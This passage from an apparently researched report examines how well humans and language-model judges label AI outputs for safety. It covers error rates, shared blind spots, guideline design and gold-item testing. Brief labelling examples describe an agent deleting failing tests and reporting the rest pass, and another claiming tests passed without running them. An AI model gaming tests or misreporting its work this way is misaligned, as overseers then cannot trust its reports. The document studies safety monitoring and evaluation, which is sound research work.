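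Most of those replies were safe, so the match rates are weak evidence of how often the judges missed unsafe ones. The published kappas are consistent with a sample of 15 unsafe replies, of which each judge caught 14. That is 93%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%. The evidence on false alarms is stronger because it comes from 170 safe replies, of which one judge wrongly flagged 6 and the other 7.

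Raad and colleagues used a much larger sample of 3,356 replies, which their human labellers had called aligned or misaligned. The next table compares these results with the two studies above, using the prompt that named human-rights principles. Its last column shows the accuracy each judge would have on a sample that was half unsafe, if its error rates stayed the same. This accuracy is the figure to compare with the 53% or 57% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

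| Study and judge | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs wrongly flagged | Accuracy on a half-unsafe sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral classifier | 98% | 14% | 92% |
| Said and Sani, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 13% | 87% |
| Raad and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11% | 89% |
| Raad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 9% | 87% |
| Raad and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast | 79% | 7% | 86% |
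| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 4% | 95% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash | 93% | 4% | 95% |

Differences in sampling probably explain much of the gap. None of these studies limited its check to replies that another classifier had flagged, so their samples could include easy refusals. Raad and colleagues also left out every reply that their labellers had called partly aligned, which removed many of the hardest cases.

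Results on the same material also depend on the judge. The fourth judge that Raad and colleagues tried, a Qatari model called Fanar, caught only 26% of the misaligned replies it judged. A safety filter stopped it from judging about a third of the sample, and blocked misaligned replies more often than other replies. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the share Fanar caught to 45%, but barely changed the other judges' results.

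Two judges that agree well with human labels can still label different shares of replies as unsafe. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, replacing Claude Haiku 5.5 with Qwen3.8-Flash as the judge raised the share of Gemini's replies labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. Qwen flagged nearly everything that Haiku flagged, which suggests that Qwen required less detail to label a reply useful.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of newer judges from that of easier samples. The labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* are public, so a team could test a newer judge on the replies that older judges got wrong.

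### Regulated advice and explicit violence

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared how six models judged two kinds of harm. One set of 300 questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 concerned more obvious harms, such as violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered all the questions, and the six models judged both the questions and the answers. There were no human labels, so the study measures how consistent the judges were, not how accurate.

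The judges largely agreed that the questions about violence were not safe, and none called more than about 7% of them safe. For the regulated questions, the share called safe ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 27B to 81% for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of that spread comes from a middle category, "dual use", where Gemma put 59% of the questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of the answers that gave regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The prompt asked whether each answer was safe but didn't say whether a model may give this kind of advice, so it allowed Haiku's stricter rule. A developer could probably remove much of this disagreement by stating whether the model may give financial advice, and with what warnings.

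The answers being judged also explain part of the contrast. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused the questions about violence or gave standard disclaimers, so agreement on those answers shows that judges recognise a refusal, but not that they would recognise violent instructions in a reply that complied.

Harm can be hard to spot when the reply sounds reasonable. Raad and colleagues, for example, asked ChatGPT whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. It said yes, out of respect for the prisoner's autonomy. The human labellers called this misaligned, because under international law the prisoner's consent can't justify the experiments. Raad and colleagues argue that ordinary safety filters would miss such replies. They tested only prompted judges, though, and all except Fanar caught most of these replies, since a judge given the principle to check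 doesn't need offensive language as a clue.

The same judges disagreed widely on the partly aligned replies, where they had to choose one label or the other. GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of these replies misaligned, while Fanar labelled 9% misaligned. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the range but did not change the judges' order from strictest to most lenient.

### The same reply in different languages

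Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi to test whether language changes a judge's label. The table shows how often each judge's safety labels matched across these languages and English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

| Judge | Regulated advice | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% (0.46) | 95% (0.80) |
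| GPT-4o-mini | 100% (undefined) | 85% (0.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% (0.58) | 94% (0.76) |
| Command A | 99% (0.09) | 95% (0.37) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% (0.51) | 97% (0.79) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% (0.29) | 95% (0.75) |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges of regulated advice, but the low alphas support this less than they seem to. Four of the six judges changed their labels less often on regulated advice than on obvious harms, and their alphas are low because they gave almost every answer the same label. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers itself, gave them all the same label in every language. Its labels were perfectly consistent, but it may have failed to detect any problems.

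The figures for Gemini and Haiku are more worrying because their labels on regulated advice changed with the language. Google Translate produced the translations, so some of those changes could come from translation errors rather than judging errors.

Neither agreement across languages nor the error rates from Said and Sani, which combine English and Hausa, show which language a judge handles worst. A pilot by Zhou and colleagues provides a little evidence. Haiku and GPT-4o disagreed about whether 53 of Gemini's replies were unsafe, and Qwen agreed with GPT-4o on 34 of the 43 replies in English script and 8 of the 10 in Chinese script. The similar proportions suggest that the judges disagreed mainly about how much detail counts as harmful, whatever the language. Chinese has plenty of training data, so this is weak evidence about Hausa or Telugu.

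### Errors that judges share

Agreement among several judges makes a label more trustworthy if the judges make independent mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared how far the four judges agreed on each of the 100 requests with how often they were right. On several requests, they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

The researchers also checked how often each judge was right on replies that the other three had all labelled wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge's accuracy on these replies should have been about the same as its overall accuracy. For three of the judges, it was only 17% to 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On 971 replies, at most one of the four judges matched the human label. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, because a wrong human label makes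 every judge that got the reply right look wrong. But if about 5% of the labels were wrong, as the review of the contractors' work suggests, that would explain only a small part of the shared errors.

A judge may also share blind spots with the model it is judging. Said and Sani found that Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o labelled 18% safe. The two judges gave identical rates for Claude. Said and Sani interpret the gap on Gemini 3 Pro as bias towards a related model. But the comparison covered 150 replies from three models, and if each model supplied 50, the gap is four replies.

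Models share errors more in some studies than in others. In the study by Raad and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, Grok and Gemini had kappas of 0.66 to 0.70 with each other. The study's published counts give kappas of 0.73 to 0.76 between each model and the human labels. If both sets of figures cover the same replies, each model agreed more with people than with the other models, so they must have made many of their mistakes on different replies.

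## Writing guidelines that settle boundary cases

When a guideline doesn't settle a case, labellers use their own sense of what counts as harmful, which is sometimes what a researcher wants. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, labellers give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, every labeller applies the same reading, whether or not they agree with it. Someone studying how people's views of hate speech differ needs a descriptive guideline, while a company training a filter to enforce its policy needs a prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues warn that if nobody chooses between the two, the labels neither record people's views properly nor follow a consistent rule.

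The choice also determines whether disagreement is information about the labellers or a sign that the rule has a gap or someone misapplied it.

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were unusually hard, because three earlier labellers had split two to one on every one of them. Each group of 20 people got different instructions:

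| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition covered posts that were abusive and targeted a protected group or its members. People who used it agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions, probably because they still had to decide what "abusive" meant. People given the detailed criteria agreed much more. The published figures imply that the less common label made up about 17% of the labels in that group and about 20% in the other two, so agreement didn't rise just because one label became rare. The experiment doesn't show whether the labels were correct, and the gain would probably be smaller on easier posts.

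### The parts of a guideline

Labels for filters and safety evaluations usually need a prescriptive guideline. The harassment guideline that Berlin and Swanda wrote at Cisco starts with three elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. If any element is missing, the labeller doesn't flag the conversation. The guideline lists what each element includes and excludes; for example, an AI system or a hypothetical person is not a real target. Judging each element separately also helps a reviewer find the one on which two labellers disagreed.

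A guideline should give the order in which to check the elements and explain how its rules combine. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, found four relations between rules in the content policies of platforms such as YouTube and TikTok:

- An exception can override a ban, as when a platform allows violent footage that someone shares to condemn the violence.
- A condition can decide whether a ban applies at all, as when a platform bans the footage only if someone shares it to celebrate the violence.
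- One rule can change the threshold of another, for example by requiring a warning label instead of removal.
- Two rules can both apply without affecting each other.

Lu and colleagues gave ten vision-language models a policy already divided into separate rules and asked how the rules were related. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100, and some safety models scored below 7. Writers should therefore probably state how rules are related rather than rely on labellers to infer it.

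Exclusions cover cases that resemble violations but aren't. The translation requests that lowered GPT-5.5's hate-speech score needed an exclusion. Boundary rulings separate neighbouring categories and should also state whether one output can belong to both.

Worked examples are most useful near the boundary. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, on writing policies for a labelling model, recommends four to six short examples that include both violations and permitted content. Its sample policy for teenagers allows a question about why the "Benadryl challenge" is dangerous but prohibits encouragement to try it, so a labeller who reacts only to the topic will get one of the two wrong.

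The guide also recommends a route to human review for ambiguous cases. An "unclear" label can provide one, but labellers should record why they used it. Someone may be able to look up a missing fact, but if the guideline has no rule for the case, its author needs to write one. A model judge may not use an "unclear" option well. Lu and colleagues call a case "underdetermined" when missing context, such as a medical purpose or an audience of children, could change the outcome. The best model scored only 64.5 at telling these cases from decidable ones, on a measure where random guessing would score about 50 at most.

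Berlin and Swanda also use separate labels for what the user is trying to do (intent) and what appears in the conversation (content):

| | Harmful content appears | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to cause harm | The safeguards may have failed | The model probably refused |
| The user does not | Harmful material came up during a harmless request | Nothing to flag |

The lower left case could arise when a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain abuse of a real person. Separate labels would also have helped the DICES raters who marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote. But the content label covers harmful material from any source, including the user, so a team evaluating a model must also record who supplied it.

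Labelling mistakes can occur when "yes" means that a behaviour is absent. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a criterion that a medical chatbot's reply meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a reply containing only questions. Haiku's explanation correctly identified the reply as failing, but it marked the criterion as met. It is safer to ask whether the reply requests more information, so that "yes" means the behaviour is present.

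### Revising a harassment rule

Suppose a team starts with this rule:

> A conversation is harassment if it insults, threatens or humiliates a real, identifiable person. Criticism of a public figure is not harassment.

A user asks a chatbot for a news report that a named senator took bribes, and adds that the story is untrue but will spread quickly. The chatbot writes it in a calm, factual tone. The rule supports two different answers about how to label the report. One labeller might call it harassment because a false accusation humiliates the senator, while another might apply the exclusion because the report criticises a public figure.

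The team could replace it with a short series of questions:

1. Is the target a real, identifiable person? If not, answer "no".
2. Does the conversation contain an accusation that the user asked the chatbot to invent? If so, answer "yes", even if the tone is neutral. If it contains a damaging accusation and you can't tell whether the user invented it, answer "unclear" and note what you would need to know.
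3. Does the conversation threaten, insult or humiliate the person? If not, answer "no".
4. Does it only criticise something a public figure has said or done? If so, answer "no". Otherwise, answer "yes".

Two examples would go with it. A paragraph calling the senator's housing bill a cowardly gift to landlords gets a "no", and the bribery story gets a "yes".

The revision settles the first case but creates a new one. A joke article claiming that the senator is secretly a lizard contains an invented accusation, so it now counts as harassment. The team could exclude stories that no reasonable reader would believe, but labellers would need examples of what such a reader would believe. Or it could classify invented news stories as misinformation. Either choice can work if the guideline states it.

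Berlin and Swanda had a similar problem. The first version of their harassment guideline excluded political criticism of public figures. When they tested it on HarmBench's harmful requests, it missed 26 cases of harassment. Seventeen were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, and six had generic targets, such as a request to bully "a child". All four human labellers had labelled those 23 requests as harassment. When labellers unanimously disagree with a guideline, the guideline may need correcting.

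The guideline's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65 after several rounds of narrow changes. The published rates imply that the revised guideline still missed 19 of the 40 harassment cases in the reference labels, down from 26, and that false alarms fell from about six to four.

### Comparing people and models under the same guideline

Berlin and Swanda found that three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) were unanimous more often than three people using the same guidelines. The next table breaks this result down by category, for labels of the user's intent in 392 HarmBench conversations.

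| Category | People: not unanimous, per 1,000 | Models: not unanimous, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment, the difference is about two conversations (17 against 15). The gap is large only for non-violent crime, where people were divided on 118 conversations and models on 33.

One rule may explain much of that gap. The guideline listed piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four people didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda report about 100 similar cases. If the person who did flag them was one of the three in the comparison, this rule could account for most of the 118 split decisions. Telling the labellers about the piracy rule might then have removed most of the models' advantage.

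Two requests illustrate the human errors described earlier. The first error is choosing only one of several categories that apply. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs met every element of harassment, but only two of the four people flagged it as harassment, perhaps because the others considered it hate speech. The second error is flagging alarming content without checking the required elements. Two of the four people flagged a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although it had no identifiable target.

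The task format may partly explain why people chose only one category. The models judged one category at a time, with only that category's guideline in the prompt, while the people worked with several. Asking people a separate yes-or-no question for each category might prevent this error without changing the rules.

### What lower disagreement shows

Berlin and Swanda also tested their guidelines on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Six models labelled the conversations twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the full guideline. The reduction in disagreement of "up to" 57-fold cited in the abstract comes from one comparison. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassment intent on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when using the definition and 0.4 per 1,000 when using the guideline. Across all 30 comparisons with Opus, the median reduction was about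 fivefold, and the smallest was about 1.5-fold.

Some of this reduction would happen even if the models were no better at recognising harassment. The full guideline excludes cases that the paragraph could cover, such as hostility towards an AI system, so it leaves fewer conversations to flag, and two labellers who both flag few conversations can't disagree often.

For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspected positives and 1,000 presumed negatives, then reweighted them to match real traffic. They report as few as 16 harassment positives under the full guideline. Suspected harassment made up 0.88% of their traffic, so if all 16 were among the 200 suspected cases, they represent about 0.7 conversations per 1,000. A model that labeled every conversation safe would therefore disagree with those 16 labels at a rate of 0.7 per 1,000. Gemini and Opus disagreed about harassment intent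 at the same rate, so positive agreement would be more informative than the overall disagreement rate.

A company may have good reasons to narrow its definition of harassment, for example to exclude a user swearing at a chatbot. But a drop in disagreement can't show whether the remaining flags are correct or how much real harassment the guideline now misses.

Berlin and Swanda offer some evidence of accuracy. For non-violent crime on HarmBench, GPT-5.4's labels were closest to the human labels when it used the full guideline. But the people who wrote those labels had used the same guideline, so the comparison favours it over definitions with a different scope. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products that use such definitions. They haven't released the guidelines, so outside researchers can't repeat the test.

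Han and Kim tested whether making models agree also makes them more accurate. An editor model, which saw no human labels, rewrote the evaluation guideline clauses that five model judges disagreed on most. For comparison, the editor rewrote the same number of other clauses. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other clauses made little difference. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably improve. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

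None of these tasks was safety labelling, but Han and Kim's suggested explanation would apply there too. An editor who knows only that judges disagree can't tell which reading the human experts intended, and may choose the wrong one. Disagreement therefore helps find unclear rules, but someone who knows the category's purpose has to decide what the rules should mean.

### The revision loop

A team can revise a guideline in repeated rounds. Several labellers independently label a sample, and the team traces each disagreement to a rule or a missing fact. The person responsible for the category settles the disagreement and adds the decision to the guideline with an example. The labellers then apply the revised guideline to new outputs.

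Berlin and Swanda use models from different vendors to find disagreements and draft changes to the guidelines, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. In separate rounds, they ruled that a threat quoted in a news report is not harassing content, and that asking a chatbot to improve a threat the user has already written shows harassing intent. Most suggested changes were sound, but a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections.

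Teams check each guideline change on the conversations that prompted it. This can confirm that the ruling settles those cases, but not that it works on others, since a guideline that just listed every disputed conversation with its label would also pass. Teams need new outputs to test that. They should also relabel older outputs affected by the change, or the dataset will contain labels from two different rules.

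Adding a rule for every dispute soon makes a guideline unwieldy. The revision instructions in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) recommend first sharpening the boundaries between existing criteria. They allow a new criterion only when changes to existing ones can't cover a recurring problem, and they recommend merging criteria that differ only in wording.

Some disagreements remain after a guideline is revised. The three large models in the Cisco study still had 191 disagreements on WildChat under the full guideline, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda reviewed a random sample and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different but real provision. More than 30 of the 191 involved role-play characters aimed at real people, and more than 20 involved a conflict between the rule against slurs and the exclusion for educational use.

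Many of the remaining disputes were about how suspicious to be of the user. When a user asked how people smoke meth, GPT-5.4 flagged the question as seeking help with drug use, while Opus treated it as a request for information. The guidelines address this with a general caution setting, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted the settings differently. A specific default might work better, such as assuming a lawful purpose unless the user mentions a victim or wants to avoid detection.

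### Shifting criteria

People often don't know exactly what they want a label to mean until they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". In that study, nine participants graded a language model's attempts to extract names and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers in which most entities were proper nouns.

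The first kind of change can improve a guideline by covering a problem its author hadn't anticipated. The second is riskier for safety labels. If a chatbot's replies often contain mild insults, labellers may come to see them as normal and raise the bar for harassment. The standard would then depend on the model it is supposed to measure. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar question about whether such changes are refinements or responses to the outputs people happened to see.

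A team can reduce the risk by drawing outputs from several models and recording the reason for each ruling. "Most replies do this" is a poor reason to permit something, but "this insult has no real target" may be a good one. Labellers also need permission to correct earlier labels. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

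That study suggests that criteria probably wouldn't settle completely even with more time, because new outputs keep raising new questions. A team can freeze a version of the guideline for each evaluation and save proposed changes for the next one. Otherwise, a change in a model's safety score may come from a change in the guideline.

When the labeller is a model, scores can also change because the provider has updated the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. If the model judge's scores on these items shift, the judge must have changed, because the items haven't. After revising the guideline, the team has to review the human labels too, since some may follow the old rule.

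### Classifiers that read the policy

Changing what a guard classifier counts as unsafe usually requires retraining it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label text using a written policy the developer puts in the system prompt. The model reasons about the policy before returning a label. Because the policy is in the prompt, the developer can change a rule and test it the same day.

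This flexibility doesn't guarantee that the model applies the policy correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models labelled text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. This measure is demanding because a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right less than half the time.

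OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A trained classifier suits a stable policy with plenty of examples, while a model given the written policy is more useful when the rules are new or change often. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slower and costs more to run, OpenAI recommends using a small classifier first to select relevant text, although any violation the small classifier misses will never reach the larger model.

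The model's explanations can help a team find unclear rules, but a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the rule. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

### How long a guideline should be

OpenAI's user guide says that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 tokens works best. It also reports small but meaningful losses in accuracy when a prompt contains several policies. The guide doesn't publish the test behind the recommended length and advises developers to experiment.

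The Cisco results suggest that some models can use much longer documents. GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to GPT-5.4 even with the long harassment guideline, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model usually came close to the large models. GPT-5.4 Nano did much worse, disagreeing with Opus about harassment intent on 5.9 conversations per 1,000, compared with 0.4 for Mini. Since Nano tends to skip exclusions, adding more may not help much. These results measure agreement with Opus, so they don't show that the longer guideline made any model more accurate.

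The kind of material added to guidelines matters as well as the amount. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that examples and context brought model judges closer to human labels, but that the effect varied by subject and model. Berlin and Swanda didn't test which parts of their guidelines helped.

Human labellers in the hate-speech experiment did far better with detailed criteria than with a short definition, but the Cisco labellers still overlooked rules that were in front of them. A practical compromise is a one-page list of questions for each category, with a searchable collection of rulings for difficult cases. To test whether a ruling is needed, the team can remove it and have labellers apply the shorter guideline to new outputs that include the kind of case it covers. If their labels are just as accurate, the team can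 leave the ruling out.

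## Testing whether a labeller understands the category

The usual way to test whether a labeller understands a category is to give the labeller gold items, outputs that already have reference labels, and count the matches. A labeller can read a good guideline and still follow a different rule that gives the same labels on most outputs, so the test has to include outputs that the guideline and the other rule would label differently.

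### Choosing gold items

A quiz of randomly chosen outputs can easily fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose a labeller marks every translation of hateful text as a violation, as the grading of GPT-5.5 in effect did, and such translations make up 2% of outputs. A quiz of 50 outputs then has a 36% chance of including none of them.

The test is safer if the team lists the category's subtypes and chooses several gold items from each. The guideline's exclusions, exceptions and boundary rulings are a good starting list. Each subtype needs its own score, because a labeller who fails one subtype out of ten can still get 90% overall. Because the mix of items is artificial, the overall score can estimate accuracy on ordinary work only if the team weights each subtype by how common it is in that work.

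Matched pairs test whether a labeller is using the detail that decides the label, because the two outputs in a pair differ only in that detail. For example, a coding agent reports that every test passed. In one version the log shows the tests running, and in the other the agent never ran them. The labeller gets credit only if both labels are right. A labeller who reacts only to topic or tone will give both versions the same label, getting half of the items right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. A team can also include pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as an opening apology, and should therefore get the same label.

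A language model can write the second version of each pair, but someone has to check it. Oesterling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to edit unsafe outputs just enough to make them safe. GPT-4o sometimes only added a note that the description was fictional and left the harmful content in place. A labeller who correctly called that version unsafe would be marked wrong because the test counts it as safe.

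Labellers should also see gold items with the same information they have in ordinary work. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. The same models were less accurate when the only change was removing the reference answer from the prompt. If a test shows labellers an agent's full log, their scores are weak evidence of how well they label final replies alone.

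*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the logs it reads, so a team can't assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. It recommends correcting for a judge's errors only where the gold items cover the kind of output being judged.

Gold items can have wrong labels, which make a good labeller look worse. Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe, and the reference labeller caught 90% of the unsafe outputs but wrongly labelled 5% of the safe ones as unsafe. A perfect labeller would then appear to catch only 82% of unsafe outputs, because 18% of those the reference labeller marked unsafe would be safe. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that a team can correct for this if it knows the reference labeller's error rates and the two labellers' errors are independent. The correction fails if both labellers misread the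 guideline in the same way.

### Hidden repeats

Showing a labeller some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember them, helps to separate carelessness from misunderstanding. For example, suppose two labellers are both right 90% of the time. One makes random slips on 10% of items, so their two labels for the same item will differ about 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or on about nine of 50 repeated items. The other misreads the rule in a way that affects 10% of items, so they should repeat their wrong labels and change none of the 50.

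Repeating an item is less informative when the labeller is a model, because a model set to minimise randomness may return the same label every time for a bad reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reposted copyrighted public-health content on a blog. A DeepSeek model labelled this safe in all three reruns. It gave the same label when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice, but switched to unsafe under two other rewordings that were meant to keep the policy's meaning. This case was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often rewording changes a label, but it is a reason to test models by varying the policy's wording as well as repeating the item.

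### What a short quiz can show

A labeller who gets 9 out of 10 gold items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%. That is the 95% confidence interval from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions that works reasonably well with small samples. The interval narrows slowly as the quiz gets longer:

| Correct labels | 95% interval for true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
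| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

These intervals assume that the gold items are a random sample of the outputs the labeller will see.

A ten-item quiz is a weak filter. If the pass mark is nine, a labeller who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of passing. If the team allows three attempts with new items, the chance of passing at least once rises to 38%. A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of failing the first attempt.

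Sensitivity and specificity need separate scores, with sensitivity measured only on the unsafe items and specificity only on the safe ones. If a ten-item test has five unsafe items and the labeller catches all five, the 95% interval for sensitivity still runs from 57% to 100%.

Scores for subtypes need even more items. To show with 95% confidence that a labeller gets fewer than 10% of a subtype wrong, a team would need 29 items from that subtype, all labelled correctly. Ten subtypes would need 290 items. Few teams will set a quiz that long, but a team can mix gold items into ordinary work over several weeks and add up the results. This also measures how people label in ordinary work, since they take extra care during a quiz.

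### Why a test for people may not work for models

Short exams work for people partly because people tend to misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. As before, *f\** is the correct reading of a concept and *f* is a particular labeller's reading. Let *F*ₕ be the set of all readings that people have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions such that:

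if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

In other words, nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer every question in *S* correctly.

Suppose people misread a deception guideline in only two ways. Some think that anything that leaves the user with a false belief is deceptive, and others think that only a knowingly false statement is. Two items would then be enough:

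| Item | Correct label | Who gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads a log and reports the wrong figure in good faith | honest | people who count any false belief |
| An agent deletes the failing tests and truthfully reports that the rest pass | deceptive | people who count only false statements |

A person who labels both examples correctly must understand the rule, because the examples exclude the only way a person could misread it. A model that labels both correctly might instead have learned to flag any log in which the agent deletes a file. It would then miss an agent that falsely claims to have run tests, and wrongly flag one that deletes its temporary files.

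Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, when it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation of the concept isn't the correct one, *f\**. A keystone set designed for people is a valid test of models if models misinterpret concepts in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, however it reaches its answers. But a team can't conclude from a short exam that the model will handle other kinds of question. A large random sample of real outputs is therefore more valuable for testing a model than for testing a person, though the team still needs targeted items for rare subtypes.

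#### The experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues used the ability to define a concept as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. They then gave the models three tasks that required using the concepts they had defined correctly:

- In classification, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept.
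- In generation, it wrote an example that met certain constraints.
- In editing, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is twice the actual error rate, because guessing would get half the examples right and Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the rate so that 1 equals chance. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples, which is still much worse than the models' definitions would suggest.

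Classification is the task closest to labelling. The researchers used five true and five false examples of each literary and game-theory concept. For the psychological biases, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority label of three psychologists. Some of the models' errors on these posts may be reasonable disagreements, for example about whether someone was catastrophising.

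Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer tests that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked how the models did on further examples. Models that passed them did only modestly better.

#### Objections and later evidence

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never showed that a correct definition proves understanding in people. They also didn't give the tasks to people, so the experiment can't show that models fail differently from people. The people in the Cisco study also misapplied rules they had in front of them.

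The post also argues that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse. This criticism is fair for classification, but the post halves the generation and editing rates too, to 20% each. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, and their published standard errors fit undoubled figures for the other two tasks, so models failed about 40% of the generation and editing tasks. The post still treats the results as some evidence of a real weakness, and suggests that people would probably do better.

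The results may not apply to safety labels or to current models. None of the 32 concepts was a safety category, and newer models have replaced all seven that were tested. When models judged their own examples, the reasoning models were already much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini was inconsistent about 2% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But when models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini was inconsistent about a third of the time, more often than GPT-4o.

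Later studies have looked for similar gaps without repeating this experiment. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what someone knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points, with a Llama model recognising the mental state 99.4% of the time but answering only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another benchmark the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on one kind of applied question. Prompting and other interventions closed part of the gap. Whether a model can apply what it knows therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and on how the question is asked.

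*KLEAR* (2026) kept the knowledge that questions required fixed while making it harder to apply. Failures to apply that knowledge accounted for 37% of three Korean models' errors at the easiest of three levels and 77% at the hardest. This suggests writing easy and hard gold items that depend on the same rule. A labeller who fails only the hard ones probably knows the rule but has trouble applying it.

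The closest evidence on safety comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested how vision-language models apply content policies. LlavaGuard, a model trained for safety, scored 55.9 out of 100 at identifying which rules were relevant to a case, while a general Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0. But LlavaGuard scored only 4.7 at working out how the rules combined, while Qwen scored 25.6. Someone who tested only whether the models could identify the relevant rules would have chosen the wrong model for cases with exceptions.

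A team testing a model should therefore score the labels themselves, on many more items than it would use for a person.

### Estimating error rates without gold items

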